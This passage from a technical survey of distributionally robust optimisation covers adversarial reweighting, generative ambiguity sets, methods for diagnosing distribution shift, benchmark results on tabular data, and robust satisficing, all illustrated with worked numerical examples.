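They first train the classifier on real examples with *importance weights* q/p instead of on text from the adversary, because that training would fail if the adversary generated nonsense. Since p is unknown, they divide instead by q₀, the same kind of language model fitted to the training data. Suppose an example has a true probability of 0.02, but q₀ gives it 0.01 and q gives it 0.03. Its weight is then 3 instead of 1.5. The weights no longer have to average 1, so the weighted loss may not be the expected loss under any distribution. The adversary also can no longer introduce new text, which was a possible advantage of using a generative model.

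Keeping a network within a KL ball is also hard, so the method replaces the limit κ with a penalty of fixed strength τ, much as Sinha and colleagues do for perturbations. The adversary may therefore exceed κ. To partly correct for this, model selection ignores adversaries whose estimated divergence on validation data is above ln 10.

With this penalty, the adversary's ideal distribution multiplies the probability of each example by a factor proportional to exp((p/q₀) · ℓ/τ), where ℓ is the example's loss. This factor again contains the unknown p, so the third approximation treats p/q₀ as constant, which ignores the errors of q₀ and leaves weights proportional to exp(ℓ/τ). These are the worst-case weights for free reweighting with a KL penalty. The method now differs from free reweighting only in that the network may be unable to reproduce these weights.

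Minimising the KL divergence of q from this ideal distribution q\* would bring the two close, but the gradients are very noisy. Michel and colleagues instead minimise the divergence of q\* from q, which reduces the adversary's task to ordinary language-model training on weighted examples. Both divergences lead to the same q if the network can represent q\* exactly, but otherwise the results can differ greatly. Suppose q\* has two equal peaks at −3 and 3, and the adversary can only choose the centre of a single bell curve. Minimising the original divergence puts the curve near one of the peaks, while minimising the reversed one puts it at 0, where losses may be low. With the reversed divergence, the adversary therefore no longer maximises the loss that the classifier minimises.

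The last approximation is to the *normaliser*, the average of exp(ℓ/τ) over the training data, which scales the weights. Computing it exactly requires the loss on every example at every step, so the method averages over the last few batches instead. Some of these losses are out of date, and the batches may miss rare examples with very large weights.

The two networks then take gradient steps simultaneously. Neither problem is convex, so the process may not converge, and an equilibrium may not exist. In a small test with a linear classifier, simultaneous training on the original objective always diverged. Adding a KL limit raised accuracy on the worse of two groups to 58.4%, with large differences between runs. The approximate objective reached 64.3% with much steadier results, but it lacks a clear guarantee.

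### Tests on biased text

Michel and colleagues built BiasedSST from film reviews by adding "so ," to the start of 95% of negative reviews and 5% of positive ones. A classifier can do well on average by using only this phrase. The label and the presence or absence of the phrase define four groups. ERM and the generative adversary were trained without group labels. ERM reached 95.1% average accuracy but only 2.2% on the worst group. The generative adversary raised worst-group accuracy to 35.0% and lowered average accuracy to 84.2%. Group DRO, which trains on the known groups, reached 67.7% worst-group accuracy and 77.9% average accuracy.

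Accuracy on the worst validation group depended heavily on when training stopped. Selecting the model with the best average validation accuracy gave 0%. Michel and colleagues instead saved adversaries from different stages of training and chose the model with the best worst-case performance against them, which gave about 32%. Selecting with the true groups gave 51%.

They also trained classifiers to detect toxic language, a task where errors can be more common for some dialects. Each group combined a label with one of four varieties of English. On DWMW17, a set of 25,000 tweets, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 53.2% to 69.1% without lowering average accuracy. But when they used group labels to choose the model, worst-group accuracy was only 63.1%, although this information should have helped. Differences of a few points on these datasets may therefore not be meaningful.

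### Learning the weights directly

The generative adversary only reweights real examples, so it doesn't need to be able to generate text. *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios* (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2022) replaces it with a network that gives each example a score f(x, y). The example's weight is exp(f) divided by the sum of exp(f) over the batch. This removes q₀, the reversed divergence and the running normaliser, but keeps the KL penalty and the simultaneous gradient steps. The method also works for images, for which the generative version was too slow.

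An example's weight now depends on the other examples in its batch, so small batches again weaken the adversary. On BiasedSST, worst-group accuracy was 37.5% with batches of 4 and 44.2% with batches of 64. The table shows the main worst-group accuracy results, including those on FDCL18, a larger dataset of 100,000 tweets.

| Training | BiasedSST | FDCL18 | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
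| ERM | 2.2% | 19.6% | 68.3% | 40.3% |
| Free reweighting, KL | 28.1% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 43.3% |
| Generative adversary | 35.0% | 30.3% | not reported | not reported |
| Learned weights | 50.7% | 53.5% | 73.5% | 55.8% |
| Group DRO, known groups | 67.7% | 55.2% | 85.6% | 89.2% |

Learned weights did almost as well as using known groups on FDCL18, but far worse on CelebA. Their advantage over free reweighting may arise because a systematic pattern, such as a missing phrase, is easier for a network to learn than a set of unrelated errors. When Michel and colleagues gave 10% of the BiasedSST training examples random labels, average accuracy fell by about 5 points with learned weights and about 20 with free reweighting.

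In a toy problem, Michel and colleagues let the adversary take several gradient steps for each step of the classifier, which should bring it closer to the true worst case. Robust accuracy fell, especially with larger adversaries. They suggest that a large adversary with enough time approaches free reweighting and takes on its weaknesses. The method thus seems to work partly because the adversary does not fully reach the worst case. The shifts it protects against depend on the network, the step sizes and the length of training, so nobody can state the guarantee in advance as a set of shifts.

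### Generative ambiguity sets

Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, train the learner on generated examples to cover inputs missing from the data. They claim that their ambiguity sets are both expressive and tractable. They mainly use a *diffusion model*, a network that learns to remove noise from data and can then turn pure noise into new examples. The ambiguity set contains every distribution the network can produce while its error in reconstructing the nominal data stays below a budget ε.

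They prove that this budget limits the KL divergence of the nominal distribution from the generated one, up to terms that do not depend on the network's adjustable parameters. An ordinary KL ball limits the divergence in the opposite direction, which rules out inputs that never occur in the nominal distribution. Under this budget, the adversary may add such inputs but cannot entirely remove those that do occur.

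The divergence bound alone still allows unrealistic new inputs. A mixture of 90% the nominal distribution and 10% any other distribution has a divergence of at most −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. Any protection against unrealistic inputs has to come from the network's design and training.

The network also limits which distributions the adversary can represent. Wen and Yang assume that the network can approximate every possible test distribution to within a Wasserstein distance Γ. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, the approximation adds at most LΓ to the error in the worst-case loss. With L = 5 and Γ = 0.1, the computed worst case could be 0.5 too low even after a perfect search. The learner cannot measure Γ without knowing the possible test distributions.

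In each round of the algorithm, the adversary adjusts the generator to raise the learner's loss, with a penalty that grows whenever the reconstruction error exceeds ε. The generator then produces a new dataset, and the learner takes a gradient step on it. Wen and Yang prove that the adversary's error shrinks like 1/√K after K rounds, and that the learner approaches a point where its robust objective is nearly flat.

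However, the proof assumes that in every round the adversary finds the exact maximum of its penalised objective over all the network's parameters. This objective is generally not concave, and the algorithm only takes gradient steps, which can stop at a local maximum. The theorem therefore shows that the robust problem is tractable if another problem that looks equally hard is tractable. Replacing an infinite space of distributions with a finite list of parameters makes gradient methods possible but does not guarantee polynomial running time. If the search misses the maximum, the reported loss is an inner approximation even for the distributions that the network can represent.

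The empirical results are better than this theory requires. Wen and Yang trained models to forecast carbon emissions from electricity on data from California in 2023 and 2024, and tested them on 14 datasets from other years or from Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom. Their method had the lowest error on all 14. Its mean squared error averaged 0.0163, compared with 0.0259 for the generative adversary of Michel and colleagues, 0.0288 for a KL ball and 0.0450 for ordinary training. But fine-tuning the ordinary model on examples from a diffusion model, with no adversary, lowered the error to 0.0271, which is about 62% of the full improvement. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the extra data instead of the search for a worst case.

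## How well the assumed shifts match real ones

Many tests so far have used shifts that researchers designed, such as new backgrounds behind pictures of birds. *Natural shifts*, by contrast, are differences between datasets collected in different places or periods for ordinary purposes. Under natural shifts, robust training has seldom beaten ordinary training with a well-chosen model. The relation between inputs and labels also changes more often than the field's focus on covariate shift would suggest.

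### Splitting a loss of performance into X and Y|X

When a model does worse on new data, the inputs may have changed, or the same inputs may now have different labels. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* divides the drop in performance between these two causes, and the main study of tabular data relies on its method.

Write R_P(x) for the model's average loss on input x when labels follow the training distribution P, and R_Q(x) for its average loss when they follow the target distribution Q. The two can only be compared at inputs that occur in both datasets. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) therefore introduces a shared distribution S over inputs, with density proportional to

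p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

where p and q are the input densities in the two datasets. S puts little weight on any input that is rare in either one. The change in loss from P to Q is then the sum of three differences:

- the average of R_P under S minus its average under P, which is due to X;
- the average of R_Q − R_P under S, which is due to Y|X;
- the average of R_Q under Q minus its average under S, which is again due to X.

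Here is an example with two kinds of patient.

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training data | 80% | 20% |
| Share of target data | 20% | 80% |
| Share under S | 50% | 50% |
| Error rate with training labels | 10% | 20% |
| Error rate with target labels | 15% | 30% |

The overall error rate rises from 12% to 27%. The three differences are 3, 7.5 and 4.5 percentage points, so the Y|X shift accounts for half of the increase.

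The densities are unknown in practice, so the analyst trains a classifier to tell which dataset an input came from. The analyst then gives more weight to training examples that resemble target examples, and to target examples that resemble training examples. This method needs labels from the target, so it can explain a failure only after it happens and cannot predict one.

The diagnosis can guide the choice of remedy. In case studies that predict employment from 2018 US census data, the paper considers reweighting the existing data, recording a missing variable, and collecting new data from the target population. Reweighting inputs cannot correct a Y|X shift, because the old labels are wrong for the target population whatever their weight.

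The split depends partly on the choice of S. In the example, the Y|X part would be 6 points if R_Q − R_P were averaged over the training inputs and 9 if it were averaged over the target inputs. The split also depends on which variables the data include. Adding smoking to the medical records in the earlier example would turn a Y|X shift into a covariate shift, even though the patients would be the same.

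### The tabular testbed

In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested robust methods on natural shifts in tabular data. The paper is a later version of the one by Liu and colleagues that compared incomes in California. Its 2025 revision covers 8 datasets, 172 pairs of distributions and 45 methods, including ERM and many forms of DRO. Most methods have settings to choose, so the comparison includes 90,000 configurations.

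Y|X shifts were the most common in the testbed. Machine learning research has concentrated on covariate shift, and Liu and colleagues had already objected that existing benchmarks implicitly do the same. The finding may not hold for other kinds of data. The 172 pairs come from only 8 datasets, so many are probably related. Tables also tend to omit things that affect the label, whereas a photograph usually shows whatever a person would need to label it.

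The robust methods did no better than the ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues examined the DRO methods to find out why, and found that the model type and settings affected performance more than the ambiguity set or its radius did. One of the model types was LightGBM, which uses *boosting* to build many decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. This finding makes many published comparisons hard to interpret. If a robust neural network beats an ordinary one by two points, but switching to boosted trees would have gained four, the model type mattered more than the ambiguity set.

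*Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (2026) offers one explanation for why boosted trees do well: hidden variables drive many real shifts in tabular data, and boosting can infer groups of examples within which predictions remain stable when those variables change. If so, an ordinary method already provides some of the protection that DRO is meant to add.

*Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*, a 2026 commentary that uses customer churn as its example, still recommends DRO for such data when the target data are unavailable during training. The argument for preparing in advance is reasonable, but it gives no basis for choosing which set of distributions to prepare for. Wang and colleagues want researchers to study the shifts in their data before designing a method.

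### TableShift and shifts over time

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) introduced a benchmark of 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, each with a distribution shift, from areas such as finance, education, public policy and healthcare. Across models, accuracy on the target distribution rose almost linearly with accuracy on the training distribution. Practitioners can therefore do much to improve accuracy after a shift by improving accuracy before it.

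Some robust methods narrowed the gap between training and target performance but lowered accuracy on the training distribution. The gap alone can be misleading, since a method can halve it by lowering training accuracy from 90% to 85% while target accuracy stays at 80%.

The gap was strongly correlated with the change in label proportions. This may partly be what Wang and colleagues observed, because a change in label proportions usually changes P(Y|X) too, as in the influenza example. The correlation would favour an ambiguity set for label shift only if the distribution of inputs for each label had stayed the same, which the correlation alone cannot establish.

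*Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) contrasts TableShift, which compares domains such as regions or groups, with TabReD, a newer benchmark of shifts over time. TabReD's developers argue that all tabular data are temporal, so the test data should come from a later period than the training data. A random split puts rows from the same months in both the training and test sets, which hides any change between months.

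### Images and text

The best-known evidence on images dates from 2020. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared methods for generalising to new kinds of picture, such as from photographs to sketches, and found that carefully tuned ERM matched the best of them. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released WILDS, a benchmark of ten datasets with natural shifts. One task is to recognise tumours in tissue from a hospital missing from the training data. An ordinary network was about 93% accurate on the training hospitals and about 70% on the new one. Group DRO, with the hospitals as its groups, reached about 68% there. Its ambiguity set contains only mixtures of the training hospitals, and the new hospital was outside that set because no mixture reproduces another hospital's staining and scanning.

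Broader training data have since narrowed some of these gaps. In 2021, Radford and colleagues reported that CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures from the internet, closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on the ImageNet test set and on naturally shifted versions of it. This approach changes the nominal distribution instead of the adversary, so fewer later inputs are new to the model.

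More data may help less when the input omits something important, which can happen with text as well as tables. For example, the same words may be a joke between friends and an insult between strangers, and the text may not show which it is. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) divide shifts in text into observable and unobservable parts. They argue that established methods address only the observable part, and that the omitted variables can distort both training and evaluation.

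### Foundation models for tables

A *tabular foundation model* is a network pretrained on many tables. It reads a new labelled table as context and predicts the labels of further rows without changing its parameters. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine such models and found the same relationship between performance before and after a shift as in older tabular models. The strongest ones needed more memory and computing power than standard deployments have.

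In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (October 2026), Kim, Jo and Chae compared tabular foundation models with boosted trees and DRO on five standard datasets. For each of several attributes, they combined the attribute with the label to form four groups, then measured accuracy in the worst group. They did the same for income prediction from US census data, both within a state and with training and test data from different states. The table shows average accuracy in per cent. The figures for the CVaR, chi-square and KL sets come from earlier work by Tong and colleagues, whose datasets and groups Kim and colleagues reused.

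| Method | Five datasets, mean of groups | Five datasets, worst group | Income, same state, worst group | Income, new state, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, neural network | 72.1 | 44.7 | 63.7 | 62.6 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 72.9 | 46.0 | 66.1 | 64.3 |
| CVaR | 69.1 | 45.6 | 66.4 | 60.9 |
| Chi-square | 70.0 | 47.8 | 65.0 | 60.9 |
| KL | 69.0 | 43.2 | 65.0 | 61.2 |
| TabPFN (foundation model) | 73.8 | 47.9 | 66.8 | 64.2 |
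| TabPFN, group DRO with estimated groups | 79.3 | 72.6 | 71.1 | 68.3 |
| Group DRO with true groups | 76.5 | 71.8 | 78.0 | 76.0 |

On the five datasets, models trained with the three sets that reweight individual examples came within about three points of ERM on the worst group, and all three had lower mean accuracy than ERM. Their results also varied by several points between runs. On income prediction, they did slightly better than ERM within a state and slightly worse in new states, where there is a natural shift as well as differences between groups. XGBoost did better than all three in the new states.

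Group DRO had a far larger effect, raising worst-group accuracy on the five datasets by almost 25 points. To apply it without group labels, Kim and colleagues clustered the training rows of each class by TabPFN's internal representation of them. They then adjusted only 8,320 of the model's 53 million parameters, the ones that control how much attention the model gives each labelled row when it classifies a new one.

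The estimated groups have to be roughly right. Worst-group accuracy on the five datasets fell from 72.6% with two clusters per class to 61.4% with eight. This fits the theorems of Hu and colleagues, since smaller groups bring the adversary closer to reweighting single examples. When Kim and colleagues trained on data from Massachusetts and tested on data from Michigan, using the estimated groups lowered worst-group accuracy from 71.9% to 66.4%, while using the true groups raised it to 76.4%.

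### Why robust training often fails to help

Several things could explain these disappointing results. The ambiguity set may have the wrong shape or radius, training may fail to find the robust model, or there may be no single model that does well on both distributions.

Kim and colleagues' results help separate some of these explanations. Group DRO improved worst-group accuracy by about 27 points over ERM and also raised the mean, so a single model can serve all the groups much better than ERM does. They also tried a chi-square uncertainty set on TabPFN, adjusting the same 8,320 parameters. Worst-group accuracy was 47.3% with no adversary, 47.2% at the smallest radius they tested, and between 37% and 38% at the others. None of the tested radii improved on this baseline, so a poorly chosen radius is an unlikely explanation.

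This leaves the shape of the set as the most likely cause. Optimisation could still have failed, because the chi-square objective may be harder to minimise than the group one. However, when Zhai and colleagues saw DRO fail on the COMPAS data, its training loss fell as it should. A more important limitation is that the test measured accuracy in groups, so a set that reweights groups had the right shape by construction. The experiment shows how much shape matters for group shifts, but not how often real shifts are group shifts.

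The testbed of Wang and colleagues uses natural shifts, but its main results separate the explanations less clearly. The radius had little effect, which suggests that choosing a better one would not have been enough. But the sets may all have failed to include the real Y|X shifts, or there may have been no good model.

A Y|X shift can make it impossible for one model to do well on both distributions. Suppose that, for some input, the label is 1 with probability 0.9 in training and 0.3 in the target. A model that predicts 0.9 has an expected logarithmic loss of 0.33 in training and 1.64 in the target, where the best prediction, 0.3, has a loss of 0.61. If DRO assumes only that the probability lies between 0.3 and 0.9, it predicts 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.69 in both distributions and removes most of the avoidable loss in the target. But a prediction of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss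 for choosing the label, so a benchmark that counts correct answers would show no benefit.

In such a case, a few labels from the target would help more than a better ambiguity set. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* tested 20 models and learning strategies on 7,650 pairs of census distributions and found that even a few target examples can make a significant difference. Inputs enriched by a large language model did not consistently beat tree ensembles. The benefit of target examples is consistent with no single model suiting both distributions, but does not prove it, because target examples also help when the new inputs are merely unfamiliar.

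Training one model on labelled data from both distributions would be a more direct test. If it does well on both, a suitable model exists, and the problem is the ambiguity set or the optimisation. Using a linear model with a convex loss would then rule out the optimisation, because the learner can solve the robust problem to any desired accuracy. Comparing the robust model's loss on the target with its computed worst case also helps. A higher loss on the target means that, sampling error aside, the target lies outside the set. A much lower loss suggests that the set includes shifts more harmful than the real one.

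### Choosing the radius from partial knowledge

A set with the right shape still needs a radius. In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) ask what a learner should do when only the size or only the direction of the shift is known. They measure size by the first-order Wasserstein distance and compare DRO with *robust satisficing*, a method that Long and colleagues proposed in 2023.

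Robust satisficing has no radius. The learner names an acceptable expected loss τ, somewhat above the lowest possible on the training data, and looks for the model with the smallest k such that, for *every* distribution Q,

expected loss under Q ≤ τ + k · (distance from the training sample to Q).

The number k is the model's *fragility*. DRO limits the loss within its radius, whereas robust satisficing gives a guarantee at every distance, but the guarantee weakens as the distance grows.

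In an example from Li and colleagues, the learner chooses x between 0 and 1, the loss is |1 − xz|, and every training point is at z = 1. ERM chooses x = 1, which has zero training loss, but its loss rises by 1 for each unit that z moves. DRO makes the same choice at any radius below 1. With τ = 0.6, robust satisficing chooses x = 0.4, which has a training loss of 0.6 and a fragility of 0.4. If z moves to 3, the ERM choice has a loss of 2 and the satisficing choice has a loss of 0.2. But if z increases by less than about 0.43, ERM does better.

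Li and colleagues bound how far each method's loss on the target can exceed the lowest possible there. Apart from sampling error and a term that both methods share, the bounds are

- for DRO: L · (distance from the target to the ambiguity set) + the cost of radius r;
- for robust satisficing: k · (distance from the training distribution to the target) + ε.

Here L is the most the loss can rise per unit of distance, and ε is the gap between τ and the lowest training loss. The cost of radius r is how much the worst-case loss within r exceeds the ordinary loss for the best training decision. A larger radius reduces the first DRO term and increases the second. According to Li and colleagues, earlier bounds could not show this trade-off because they only got worse as the radius grew.

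If the size of the shift is known but not its direction, the learner can use that size as the radius. The target then lies in the set, and the first term of the DRO bound is zero. For robust satisficing, Li and colleagues set τ to the ERM solution's worst-case loss within the same radius. The second terms of the two bounds are then about equal, but robust satisficing still has its first term, so the comparison favours DRO.

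Suppose instead that the learner knows the direction, for example that demand will rise, and has to guess how far. DRO takes the distance to the guessed distribution as its radius, but its set extends equally far in every direction, so the learner pays for protection against shifts already known to be irrelevant. Robust satisficing sets τ to the ERM solution's loss under the guessed distribution. Its bound is better when

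guessed distance / true distance ≤ 1 − k/L,

again ignoring sampling error. If k is 40% of L, the guess must be at most 60% of the true distance. When the guess is correct or too high, the bounds do not settle which method is better.

Li and colleagues tested these rules on a merchant who stocks two products. Running short costs 3 per unit for one product and 5 for the other, while an unsold unit costs 1. They let the adversary move only the average demands, because the full Wasserstein set would leave the ERM decision unchanged for this loss. When the size of the shift was known, DRO did better overall across 500 random directions than robust satisficing, which did worse than ERM. DRO protects mainly against a shortage of the second product, so it helped most when demand for that product rose. When the direction was known instead, robust satisficing could beat DRO if demand rose mainly for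 the second product and the guessed size was far too low. If demand rose mainly for the first, both methods protected against a shortage of the wrong product, and larger guesses made them worse.

Which method does better depends on costs as well as distances. In a second experiment, ten stores order stock in advance, and can later move it between stores or place emergency orders at 30 per unit. The true rise in demand had size 4. When the guessed size was far too low, robust satisficing had lower total costs than DRO. When it was too high and advance orders cost only 5 per unit, DRO led to far more stock than the stores needed. At 20 per unit, the orders under DRO were more cautious, and robust satisficing cost more.

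Knowledge of a shift's direction or size is probably more common in planning than in prediction. A retailer may know that demand is growing, and a hospital could measure how far its patient records moved from one year to the next. But the hospital's figure would combine changes in the inputs with changes in the labels, so two shifts of equal size can have very different effects on a model, depending on whether P(Y|X) changed.
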